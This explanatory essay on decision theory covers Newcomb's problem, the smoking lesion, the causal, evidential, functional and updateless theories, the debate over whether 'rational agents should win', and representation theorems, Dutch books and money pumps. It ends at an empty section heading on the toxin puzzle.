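# Is winning the only criterion for choosing a decision procedure, and does the dispute matter in practice?

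## What do decision theorists disagree about?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and desires. The leading theories usually agree, but they disagree when a choice is correlated with something it does not cause, as when someone has already predicted the choice and acted on the prediction. Philosophers have argued over such cases for more than fifty years, and Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, sees no consensus in sight. They also disagree about how to judge a theory of choice. Some hold that rational agents should win, so a way of choosing that predictably does badly must be a bad one, while others think a choice can be rational even if people who choose differently will predictably end up richer.

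### Newcomb's problem

The argument began with a case that the physicist William Newcomb thought of in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In its usual form, a transparent box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before you arrived, a predictor with an excellent record forecast your choice. She put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. Nothing you do now will change what the boxes contain.

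| | She foresaw one box | She foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick wrote only that you have enormous confidence in the predictor. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set her accuracy at 99%, which makes the arithmetic easy. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because in Nozick's version she also leaves the box empty if she expects you to let chance decide.

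People split on this, and most of them find their own answer obvious. After *Scientific American* described the problem in 1973, readers sent in a flood of letters. Nozick went through them for Martin Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's Problem* and, among the first 148 that tried to resolve the problem, counted 89 for one box and 37 for both. (Of the rest, five proposed some form of cheating, thirteen thought the set-up impossible or inconsistent, and four thought that such a predictor could not exist.)

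### Two readings of "if"

Both sides can claim to be maximizing expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome; here dollars can stand in for it, on the simplifying assumption that twice the money is twice as good. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

A is the act. S stands for each "state" in turn, where the states are a list of ways the world might be, exactly one of which is true. Σ means to add up the results for every state.

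The formula uses P(S if A) rather than P(S) because the probability of S can depend on whether the agent does A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He mistakenly treats his chance of passing as the same whatever he does. The formula has to use the probability of passing if he studies and the probability of passing if he doesn't. Decision theorists agree on this, but they disagree about what "if" means here.

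Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability P(S | A), which is how likely the state S is once you learn that you do the act A. Under EDT, you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out.

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Learning that you take one box makes it 99% likely that the million is there. Learning that you take both makes it 1% likely. So:

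One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An evidential decision theorist takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were far less accurate. Many of Gardner's correspondents calculated that the break-even accuracy is 50.05%.

In causal decision theory (CDT), the "if" is about effects. According to CDT, you should choose the act with the best expected effects, so the relevant probability is how likely the state would be if you intervened to do the act. A common notation for this, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is do(A), which means setting the act to A, revising everything the act causes, and leaving everything else unchanged.

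EU(A) = Σ P(S | do(A)) × U(A and S)

The contents of the closed box belong to "all the rest". Call the probability that it holds the million *p*. Since your act does not affect the box, *p* is the same in both lines:

One box: *p* × $1,000,000

Two boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the value of *p*. Suppose a causal decision theorist expects to take both boxes, and so puts *p* at 1%. She then values two-boxing at $11,000, the same figure as the evidential theorist. They disagree about one-boxing, which he values at $990,000. She values it at only $10,000, because leaving the $1,000 behind would not change what is in the closed box, which is probably empty.

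Two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every column of the table, so the case for it does not really depend on the arithmetic. Schwarz adds an argument that goes back to Nozick, in which a friend has seen inside the closed box and will signal which choice would pay you more. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. Since you already know her advice, the argument goes, you have no reason to wait for it before taking both boxes.

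One-boxers can answer by redrawing the table. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, David Schmidtz and Sarah Wright (2008) use the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, and taking both pays $1,000 or $1,001,000. The problem and its four payoffs are the same, but neither row dominates. To object to one of the tables, you need a rule about which columns are legitimate. One rule requires the states to be probabilistically independent of the act, which excludes the original columns because your choice is strong evidence about the prediction. Another requires only causal independence, which the original columns satisfy, so dominance applies. But as Schwarz points out, choosing between these rules is choosing between EDT and CDT, so the tables can't settle that dispute.

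### The smoking lesion

Nozick thought that the reasoning behind one-boxing also leads to absurd conclusions, and he gave a parallel case. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people toward scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player. The one-boxers' reasoning implies that he should play baseball, because an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild" because who the father is was fixed long ago.

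Brian Skyrms gave the smoking lesion example its standard form in 1980, and it has been the stock objection to evidential decision theory (EDT) ever since. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. The cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

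This is Newcomb's problem with the labels changed. Smoking corresponds to taking both boxes, refraining to taking one, and being free of cancer to finding the million. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, the evidential sums are the same, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, and by that calculation the agent should refrain. Yet refraining has no effect on whether she gets cancer, so she would be giving up a pleasure only to avoid bad evidence. Under CDT she smokes and is $1,000 better off whether or not she gets cancer, which looks like the right answer.

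Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. If the lesion works by causing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice the desire. She then already has evidence that she probably has the lesion, and lighting the cigarette tells her nothing more. The correlation between smoking and cancer disappears for her, so by EDT's own formula she should smoke. This is a good reply to this case. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, agree that the smoking lesion is badly confused and recommend that philosophers drop it, though they think other cases expose the same fault in EDT. They also point out that a version of EDT that relies on the tickle defence to recommend smoking will recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem as well.

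### When both boxes are transparent

A variant of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher's 2006 work challenges different intuitions. Both boxes are now transparent, and the predictor put the million in the second box only if she predicted that you would leave the $1,000 if you saw both boxes full. You walk in and see that both are full.

Here CDT and EDT agree that you should take both boxes. You can see the million, so your choice gives you no more evidence about it, and you are choosing between a certain $1,001,000 and a certain $1,000,000. Most people take both. Schmidtz and Wright would take only the closed box in the original problem if they could not rule out that their choice influenced the prediction, but they would take both once they could see inside. But a good predictor can anticipate this reasoning, so people who accept it will hardly ever see a full box.

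### Functional and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed functional decision theory (FDT) so that an agent could take one box and still smoke. The idea is that you should choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs that procedure or models it accurately. Their comparison is with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, and it would be silly to imagine one of them giving a different answer while the other stayed as it was. A predictor who models you well is like the other calculator. The formula is the causal one with a different thing put in the brackets after "do":

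EU(A) = Σ P(S | do(my procedure outputs A)) × U(A and S)

In Newcomb's problem the prediction now varies with the choice, so taking one box earns $990,000 on average and taking both earns $11,000, and the agent takes one. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion contains no model of anybody's reasoning, so it stays fixed and she smokes. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, she leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million, because the predictor modelled how she would respond to seeing it. If she would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, a procedure that takes only the second box when both are full earns $990,010 on average (the extra $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs), and a procedure that takes both earns $11,000.

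FDT doesn't require backward causation, but it does require the agent to imagine a fixed mathematical function giving an output that it does not give, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this, and Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* leaves the problem to future work. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill considers the gap serious enough to make FDT an unfinished theory. He also compares the three theories by which non-causal correlations they count. CDT counts none, EDT counts all, and FDT counts only those that run through the agent's algorithm.

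Wei Dai sketched updateless decision theory (UDT) in a 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where he asked what an agent should do if it knew its own source code and had to pick an output for each input. Under the later, tidier definition in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent looks for the best policy, a rule that gives an act for every observation it might make, and follows it. It judges policies by the beliefs it held before it observed anything. A small example shows why it chooses a whole policy. Someone flips a coin, shows you the result, and offers you $10 or $20, but you get nothing if your answer differs from the one you would have given had the coin landed the other way. An agent that picks both answers together takes $20 either way, while one that picks each answer separately may settle for $10 because it worries that its answers won't match.

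Under this theory, you take one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, since seeing the million does not change which policy looked best beforehand. In the smoking lesion problem, the answer depends on the version of the theory. Dai's agent works out what follows from its algorithm giving one output rather than another. Having the lesion does not follow from either output, so the agent should smoke. The LessWrong definition evaluates consequences evidentially, so the answer depends on whether the agent's prior beliefs link its policy to the lesion.

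| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Transparent version, million in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Smoke | Both boxes |
| EDT | One box | Refrain, without the tickle defence | Both boxes |
| FDT | One box | Smoke | One box |
| UDT | One box | Smoke, in Dai's formulation | One box |

### Which act, and by what standard?

One-boxers and two-boxers can fill in a table like this differently even when they agree about what is in the boxes, how good the predictor is, and who goes home with what. Nozick noticed this in the letters to Gardner, where many one-boxers supposed that their opponents were hoping to outwit the predictor. A consistent two-boxer expects to leave with $1,000 and thinks that taking both boxes is right anyway. People often use such a table to choose a theory by deciding which entries are correct and picking the theory that matches, but that treats the disputed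 question of which act is rational as the one to settle first.

Decision theorists disagree about the standard for preferring one theory of choice to another. Yudkowsky and Soares want to rank theories by the utility that their followers achieve. They refuse to let dominance decide, because each theory has its own way of imagining the alternatives and so its own notion of which acts are dominated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. That answer makes sense only if something other than the reward determines what is rational. Agreeing on which boxes to take does not settle the choice of standard. EDT also leads to one-boxing, but an evidential decision theorist can defend it by saying that rational people choose the act they would most like to learn they had chosen, without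 claiming that the theory whose followers get richest must be the true one.

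## What does it mean to say that rational agents should win?

The best-known argument for judging a decision procedure by its results is in Yudkowsky's 2008 blog essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. In it, he explains why he went looking for a decision theory but leaves out the theory he had in mind, which would have taken a small book to write up. His main reason was that "Rational agents should WIN," which his readers turned into a slogan.

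In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a superintelligence called Omega, which has been right on all 100 observed occasions. Everyone who took both boxes got $1,000, and everyone who took only the closed box got $1,000,000. According to Yudkowsky, most decision theorists would still take both boxes, and would say that the others became millionaires because Omega rewards irrational dispositions.

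He distinguishes two attitudes behind that answer. Some people think that taking both boxes is the best way to get money, since the closed box is already full or already empty. Others think that it is the reasonable choice, but that the reasonable choice happens to lose here. Yudkowsky connects this second attitude with the Hollywood idea that the impulsive Captain Kirk will always outdo the logical Mr Spock, and he dismisses it. Causal decision theorists usually hold the first view, which is harder to answer.

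### Omega pays for the choice

Yudkowsky grants that a being could favour irrational people. It might reward only those born with a particular gene, whatever they chose. Or it might reward only those who choose by listing their options alphabetically in English and taking the last one, and pay nothing to anyone who took the same option for a different reason. But Omega gives the million to anyone it expects to take only the closed box, whether they reach that choice by evidential decision theory or by superstition.

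If Omega pays the same for the same choice, however a person arrives at it, then people can use any method of reasoning without being penalized for the method itself. Yudkowsky suspects two-boxers of defending a "ritual of cognition", his phrase for a way of reasoning that people follow for its own sake rather than for its results. He then generalizes from Omega to nature, which also doesn't reward or punish methods of reasoning in themselves, and concludes that every rule is open to revision except the rule that we should win.

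A causal decision theorist will object that you can't sensibly take one box unless you believe your choice affects its contents, and that this belief is absurd once Omega has left. Yudkowsky replies that he doesn't need the belief, because he can just take the box. He would like an elegant theory that gives this answer, but he doesn't think he has to produce one before collecting the money. He also thinks people usually work in the wrong order, deciding what is reasonable and then asking whether reasonable agents get rich. He would start with the agents who leave with the most money, work out what kind of agent tends to do that, and let the answer settle what "reasonable" means.

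The agent's preferences are not open to revision in this way. Yudkowsky's example is an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee that everyone should put an upper limit on how much utility an outcome can have. Without one, McGee argued, a bookmaker could, over infinite time, sell a person a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky sets no such limit. However large the finite number of years, he would not prefer an 80.0001% chance of living that long to an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex of years. If his way of reasoning makes him lose, he will change the reasoning and keep the preference. Without this restriction, the rule of winning would not constrain anyone, since a two-boxer could "win" by deciding to like $1,000 better than $1,000,000.

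Two-boxers agree that Omega pays for the predicted choice, but they can still resist the conclusion. Omega made the prediction before you arrived, and in their view nothing you do now can improve it.

Knowing who is rich also doesn't tell you what made them rich. In the smoking lesion problem, non-smokers mostly outlive smokers, but the difference is due to their arteries. Anyone who copied the habits of the longest-lived people would give up smoking without living any longer. Yudkowsky's advice to start from the winners therefore needs a qualification, which he gives late in the essay: a method has to go if it earns systematically less "in virtue of its mere decisions". Causal decision theorists deny that one-boxers are richer because of their decisions.

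### Rachel and Irene

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends causal decision theory, illustrated this disagreement with a story in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), which Yudkowsky quotes at length. The predictor is a psychologist who offers people $1,000 and has already put $1,000,000 in the bank account of anyone likely to refuse it. Irene refuses the $1,000 and has the $1,000,000, while Rachel ends up with only the $1,000 she took.

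When Irene asks her why she isn't rich, Rachel says that she is the type who takes the money. The psychologist knew this, so the million was never in her account, and $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who refuses it. Rachel admits that she does, and Irene thinks she has won the argument. Joyce disagrees because he thinks Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice."

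Irene was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel was choosing between nothing and $1,000. Rachel would love to have had Irene's options, but she would still have taken the extra $1,000, leaving her with $1,001,000. In her view, Irene was lucky to have better options and gave up $1,000 she could have had.

Yudkowsky answers that a rational agent never ends up envying someone else's mere choice, a principle he treats as part of the definition of rationality. You can envy people their genes, if Omega pays for genes, or their cheerful temperament, but you can't claim to be more rational than Irene and also envy her for a choice you could have made yourself. "Just do the act you envy," he writes. He thinks Rachel breaks this rule. She doesn't want Irene's upbringing or theory of choice, and would be content with any route to being someone who refuses. Their bank balances differ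 only because the psychologist predicted that Irene would refuse and Rachel wouldn't.

Rachel could accept the principle, though, and deny that she breaks it. That depends on whether Irene was just lucky to have her options, as someone might be lucky to have a gene, or got them by being a person who chooses as she does. If she was just lucky, envying her options is harmless. If the options come with the choice, Rachel is wishing for a combination that a reliable predictor almost never allows, because the million is there only for people who will refuse the $1,000. Joyce can rightly point out that the account was full or empty before either woman decided anything, and Yudkowsky can rightly point out that people who take the $1,000 hardly ever find the million. The no-envy principle can't settle the matter until we know which results to credit to a choice.

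*Why one-box?*, a dialogue posted by a LessWrong user with sympathy for both sides, gives the two-boxers' answer clearly. Two-boxers can agree that rationality is about winning, that winning means ending up with the most utility, and that one-boxers are the winning type of agent. They can even agree that you should adopt a decision theory that will one-box whenever the prediction still lies in the future. But they credit a decision only with the winnings it causes, and they think the million came from the agent's type at the time of the prediction, not from the decision. When a commenter asked why anyone would care about decisions if the type brings in the money, the user replied on the two-boxers' behalf that you can control which boxes you take but not what type you were yesterday.

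The same commenter asked what you would do if Omega were offering to spare your daughter's life. Yudkowsky similarly imagines that your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal, that the open box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and that the closed box may hold one with a 95% chance. He says that if you would then wish with all your power that taking only the closed box were the reasonable choice, you should update your idea of what is reasonable. The example makes it harder to treat the problem as a debating exercise, but it also raises the stakes for the two-boxer, because a parent who takes only the closed box and finds it empty has given up a 20% chance of a cure.

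### Luck, selfishness and consolation

In April 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a follow-up because people were misreading the slogan. Some seemed to think that anyone who called himself a rationalist was supposed to get everything he wanted without effort. His new wording was that rationality is "systematized winning".

The word "systematized" excludes winning by luck. Someone who spends her savings on lottery tickets and hits the jackpot has won, but people who do this generally lose, so her method was bad. In their later paper, Yudkowsky and Soares measure success by the utility they would expect an agent to get on average if it faced the same problem repeatedly. By that measure, one bad result doesn't discredit a good method either.

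As Yudkowsky had already said in the 2008 essay, winning doesn't require selfishness or short-sightedness. An agent wins by doing well according to its own utility function, so nobody else has to lose. If you care about other people's happiness, you win by making them happy, and if you care about what happens in a million years, you win by making that go well.

Above all, Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from consoling themselves for losing. He feared that rationalists would go on using the methods they had learned even as they kept losing, telling themselves that they had been perfectly reasonable and that the universe was unfair. If people you consider irrational keep outdoing you, and you could have predicted that they would, he thinks you should reconsider what you call rational.

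It can be hard to tell bad luck from this kind of excuse. An investor who has lost money three years in a row may have a bad method, or a good method and three bad years. But two-boxers in Newcomb's problem know before they start that they will probably leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky finds the case so telling because they can't blame chance, and have to say that Omega was never going to reward a rational person.

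The short form of the slogan has kept causing trouble. *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, by another LessWrong writer, calls it "a bit of a trap". According to the post, the slogan was a response to "straw Vulcans", people so attached to the rituals of logic that they don't notice when those rituals get in the way of their goals, and to critics who treated such people as a knockdown argument against rationality. It works well enough against both, but someone who hears only that rationality is winning may reasonably ask what to do differently.

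### A being that rewards one method

The alphabetical being is a problem for Yudkowsky because it rewards a terrible way of choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares return to it in their paper with "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. This theory does badly in most situations but beats every rival when a predictor rewards exactly the agents who follow it. In another of their examples, a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT. They conclude that no decision theory does best everywhere, because for any theory you can invent a problem that punishes people for using it. They set such problems aside as unfair, but consider Newcomb's problem fair because its predictor punishes two-boxers regardless of how they came to two-box.

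Suppose the alphabetical being were real and paid well. An agent who cared only about results would want to become an alphabetizer, and a machine that could rewrite its own code might do it. Yudkowsky and Soares still wouldn't conclude that alphabetizing is the correct way to make decisions. So they accept that a rational agent can predictably end up poorer than an irrational one without being at fault, which is what two-boxers say about Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares excuse such losses when the being looks at how you reason, and two-boxers also excuse them when the being has acted on a forecast of your choice before you make it.

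Yudkowsky and Soares defend their line by distinguishing the claim that agents have no say in which decision procedure they implement from the claim that they have no say in which action they output. This is hard to reconcile with the 2008 essay, where Yudkowsky wrote that we can choose whatever reasoning algorithm we like. If we can, the alphabetical being isn't unfair, because you could adopt its favourite algorithm and collect the reward. If we can't, a committed causal decision theorist may be no more able to change the theory that makes her take both boxes than she is to change her genes.

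A partial answer is that a causal decision theorist can take one box on a whim, without changing her mind about decision theory, and if Omega predicted the whim, she will be rich. She can't fool a being that inspects her reasoning. This answer helps with people, who often act against their own theories. It helps less with an agent that computes every choice by one fixed rule, because such an agent could choose differently only if it had a different rule.

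### Is the slogan empty?

If "rational" means "whatever wins", then "rational agents should win" is true by definition, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. To get advice from it, you need a way to tell in advance which procedures win.

In *Winning isn't enough*, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who work on AI safety, look for one and don't find it. They consider four things people might mean by winning. They are mainly interested in how to form beliefs about the very long-term future, but most of what they say also applies to decision theories.

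One sense of winning is avoiding any plan that you are certain is worse for you than another plan you could have followed. Almost everyone accepts this requirement, and it rules out very little. The standard arguments show that if you never follow such a plan, an observer could describe your behaviour as maximizing expected utility with some set of starting beliefs. They don't show which beliefs those are, or that you have to decide by calculating anything.

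Winning can also mean doing well in the long run. Some methods try various strategies, keep using the ones that did best, and provably approach the best possible performance. But the proofs assume that you can see the results that matter to you and can always try again after a bad mistake. Neither assumption holds for someone who wants to know whether a new AI system will cause a catastrophe.

You could also trust whatever has worked in the past. DiGiovanni and Clifton reply that you need some reason to think that what made it work still holds. Going with your gut works decently for judging people but poorly for picking stocks, and we can say roughly why. That explanation can't rest only on past success, or you would again need a reason to expect the success to continue. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, Omega's 100 correct predictions are good evidence about the 101st because we think Omega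 is somehow working out what people will do. In the smoking lesion problem, the correlation between smoking and cancer has also been strong, but hardly anyone thinks that is a reason not to smoke.

Finally, people may say that a theory wins when it recommends what already seemed right to them. People often argue about decision theories this way, and there is nothing wrong with having intuitions about cases. But two-boxers have intuitions too, so intuitions can't be an independent measure of how well a theory performs.

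DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that we also need principles that aren't about winning, such as Occam's razor, the rule that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief. That seems right, but it mainly shows that the slogan isn't a complete guide to reasoning, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim quite that much for it. He uses "rational" as a label for his beliefs about what wins. In 2008 he believed that what wins is "Bayescraft", his name for Bayesian probability theory and the decision theory that goes with it. He points out that you can't define rationality both as winning and as Bayesian reasoning, because it would then be impossible to discover that Bayesian reasoning loses. He would give up Bayesian reasoning if some alternative systematically earned more on some problem because of the decisions it led to.

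This keeps the slogan from being empty, since a belief about what wins can be false, but it doesn't explain how he would find out that it was. To decide whether a rival method does better, he would have to weigh evidence, and he would use Bayesian methods to do so until he had a reason to stop. Yudkowsky has noticed this kind of circularity himself. As DiGiovanni and Clifton mention, he pointed out that you can't defend Occam's razor by its track record. The hypothesis that the razor worked until yesterday and will fail from now on fits that record just as well, and you need the razor to prefer the simpler hypothesis that it will keep working.

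So you have to start with some rules that you haven't justified by their results, but you can still use them to find their own faults. Suppose that a causal decision theorist learns that Omega will examine her tomorrow. Causal decision theorists accept that she should bind herself today to take one box, because doing so will cause Omega to fill it. She can therefore work out from her own theory that she would do better if she were going to take one box, even though by that theory she should take both when the time comes to choose. The slogan is more useful as a warning about situations like hers than as a definition. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that he should have put it more like that from the beginning, with winning as a sanity check on how rational you can claim to have been.

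Even a sanity check requires you to know who is winning, and Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this depends on whom you compare. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT do better among the people who can see the million, while followers of FDT do better among everyone who plays. As in the case of Rachel and Irene, the first comparison holds people's options equal and the second does not. Yudkowsky and Soares favour the second, but they have no general way to score theories, and they say that they do not yet know whether FDT is optimal or even what optimality is on a formal level.

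## Why judge a choice by the reasoning behind it?

The main alternative to judging a choice by its results is to ask whether the agent's beliefs and desires supported it when she made it. By that standard, an agent can choose correctly and still lose, even when the loss is foreseeable. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls it standard lore in decision theory that being irrational would sometimes be better for you. Yudkowsky suspects people who hold this view of making excuses, but there are positive reasons for it. Pragmatists, here meaning people who judge a way of choosing by its results, have a reply to each reason.

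### Luck

A lottery winner may still have been foolish to buy her ticket, because she knew nothing at the time that set it apart from the millions of tickets that lost. A doctor who reads the tests correctly and prescribes the standard drug has chosen well, even if the patient dies of an allergy nobody could have detected.

A choice can be right even when the person making it is certain that another would turn out better. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, distinguishes the act that is best in expectation from the act that will in fact be best. Suppose the doctor has three drugs. The first will partly relieve the illness. One of the other two is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she can't tell which is which. She should give the first drug, though she knows that one of the others is better, so we have to judge her by what she could know.

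Pragmatists accept all this, since they want to maximize expected winnings. But calculating expected winnings requires a probability for each outcome and a rule for how those probabilities depend on the act. Everyone uses the same rule for the lottery ticket, but people use different rules in Newcomb's problem, so they disagree about how much you should expect to win by taking one box. A causal decision theorist can therefore aim to maximize her expected winnings and still take both boxes.

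A pragmatist who tries to avoid the rule by comparing what one-boxers and two-boxers take home still has to explain which correlations should count, which is what the theories disagree about. The two-boxer accepts the averages but, as with the smokers in the lesion case, denies that they show what her own act would achieve.

The argument from luck shows that a record of results can't replace a theory of how acts relate to outcomes. It doesn't favour two-boxing, since an evidential decision theorist can accept every step of it.

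### What a representation theorem proves

Mathematics might supply the rule if results can't. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares write as though only intuitions about cases supported the standard theories, when general arguments support them too. The best known of these arguments are representation theorems.

Joyce (2005), in *Decision Theory*, explains how they work. You start with an agent's preferences between acts, without assuming any probabilities or utilities. You then propose constraints, called axioms, and argue that any rational person's preferences would satisfy them. One axiom forbids cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Another, called independence, says that if two acts have the same consequences unless some event happens, your preference between them should depend only on what they lead to if it happens. For example, when two bets on a match both pay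 $10 if rain stops play, the $10 is no reason to prefer either bet.

The theorem proves that if your preferences satisfy all the axioms, some set of probabilities and utilities fits them, meaning that you prefer one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. So accepting some modest-looking rules about preference commits you to the much less obvious rule of multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding up. You needn't do the sums yourself, since Joyce treats expected utility as a standard for assessing choices, and a person could meet it by habit.

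This suits people who judge a choice by the reasoning behind it. If someone's preferences don't fit the formula, she must have broken one of the axioms, and we can look for the mistake without waiting to see how her choices turn out.

The axioms are more questionable than they look, though. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, you first choose between a certain $1,000,000 and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5,000,000, an 89% chance of $1,000,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the certain million. Then you choose between an 11% chance of $1,000,000 and a 10% chance of $5,000,000, and most people switch to the larger prize. The second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1,000,000 removed from both options, so the switch violates independence. Joyce thinks the people who switch may be misjudging the risks, since the same insurance policy would cover the extra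 risk in both gambles. Others think the axiom is wrong.

A person can also prefer as if they had certain beliefs without actually having them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) go further and argue that representation theorems can't serve as the foundations of decision theory.

For years, these theorems seemed to favour EDT. Ethan Bolker had proved one that fits EDT, while CDT had nothing as good. The dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* had derived a theorem for Skyrms's version of CDT, but Joyce, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (1999), still called the lack of an adequate theorem CDT's main foundational shortcoming. He held that no decision theory is complete without one, and he set out to provide one for CDT.

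Joyce's theorem covers a general theory in which you value each act on the supposition that you do it. The theory becomes EDT if supposing an act means treating it as something you have learned, and CDT if it means imagining that you bring the act about and following its effects. The theorem put CDT on the same footing as EDT without showing that either is correct. The axioms don't settle the question either, because evidential theorists apply the independence axiom only where acts are no evidence about the state of the world, while causal theorists apply it only where acts have no influence on that state. In Newcomb's problem your act is evidence about the box but doesn't influence it, so only causal theorists apply the axiom there.

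Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that Joyce's theorem could be adapted to FDT straightforwardly. Schwarz doubts it, because FDT seems to break two of the theorem's conditions:

- Your probabilities must stay coherent when you suppose an act. But an FDT agent supposes that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. If she goes on believing basic arithmetic, she is certain of some premises while rejecting what follows from them.
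- When you suppose an act, you must suppose that you do it. Imagine a blackmailer who rarely threatens people he expects to refuse. When an FDT agent considers refusing, she supposes that her procedure refuses, and in that case he probably never threatens her and she has nothing to refuse.

Schwarz adds that he would regard a theorem for FDT as optional if its inventors hadn't claimed to have one. A pragmatist can reply that the work is unfinished, and philosophers defended CDT for about twenty years before Joyce gave it a theorem he considered adequate. She can also ask why anyone should obey the axioms. A traditional answer is that people who break them can be made to lose money, which sounds like judging by results.

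### Sure losses

Joyce describes a shopper who prefers an expensive shirt to a mid-priced one for its style, the mid-priced one to a cheap one because it will last, and the cheap one to the expensive one for its price. Suppose she owns the expensive shirt and will pay a dollar for any swap she prefers. She swaps to the cheap one, then to the mid-priced one, then back to the expensive one. This sequence, called a "money pump", leaves her with the shirt she started with and three dollars less.

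A Dutch book does the same to someone's beliefs. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) gives the example of Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. He is happy to pay £50 for a bet that pays him £100 if she is both, and to accept £40 for a bet on which he must pay £100 if she is an astrophysicist. Taking both bets leaves him £10 down. If Sarah is both, the two £100 payments cancel out. If she is an astrophysicist but not an activist, he loses another £100. If she isn't an astrophysicist, nobody pays any more. In general, if your betting odds violate the rules of probability, somebody can construct a set of bets at those odds that guarantees you a loss overall.

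Joachim's beliefs won't necessarily lose him money, which is a reason to doubt that the loss itself is what's wrong with them. He could refuse to bet, or never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit him. A generous bookmaker could even use the same beliefs to enrich him, by buying the first bet from him at £60 and selling him the second at £30, prices he considers fair. Joachim would then be sure to gain at least £30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Alan Hájek with the name "Czech book" for this reversal. Hájek also restated the original argument so that the reversal doesn't cancel it out, but someone with incoherent beliefs might still profit from them.

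The other reading is that the loss is only a symptom. Frank Ramsey, who introduced the argument in the 1920s, wrote that such a person's choices would depend on exactly how you offered him the options, which would be absurd. The philosopher Brad Armendt calls this a "divided mind". A bet on Sarah being an astrophysicist pays whenever the bet on her being both pays, and sometimes when it doesn't, yet Joachim thinks the first bet is worth half as much. We can see the mistake before anyone offers him a bet. Similarly, Joyce thinks the shopper's problem is that she hasn't weighed style, durability and price together, and she would have that problem even if nobody ever charged her for a swap.

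If the loss is a symptom of faulty reasoning, we can judge reasoning by a standard that doesn't depend on how anyone fares. But even a guaranteed loss doesn't show which part of the agent is at fault. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* compares Joachim to a man who, whenever he falls in love, lives on mud and leaves for a week. We would call his diet irrational, but not his love. Joachim's mistake may likewise be in how he acts on his beliefs. Even if rationality requires him to bet as he believes, it surely requires him to correct any irrational beliefs first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the narrower conclusion that, if we assume he evaluates bets by his degrees of belief, his way of evaluating options is defective.

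A pragmatist could prefer the first reading and say that inconsistency matters only because it loses money. But this doesn't give her an argument against two-boxers, who violate no rule of probability by leaving with $1,000. By causal standards, it is the one-boxer who accepts a sure loss, by giving up $1,000 whatever the closed box contains.

### The toxin puzzle

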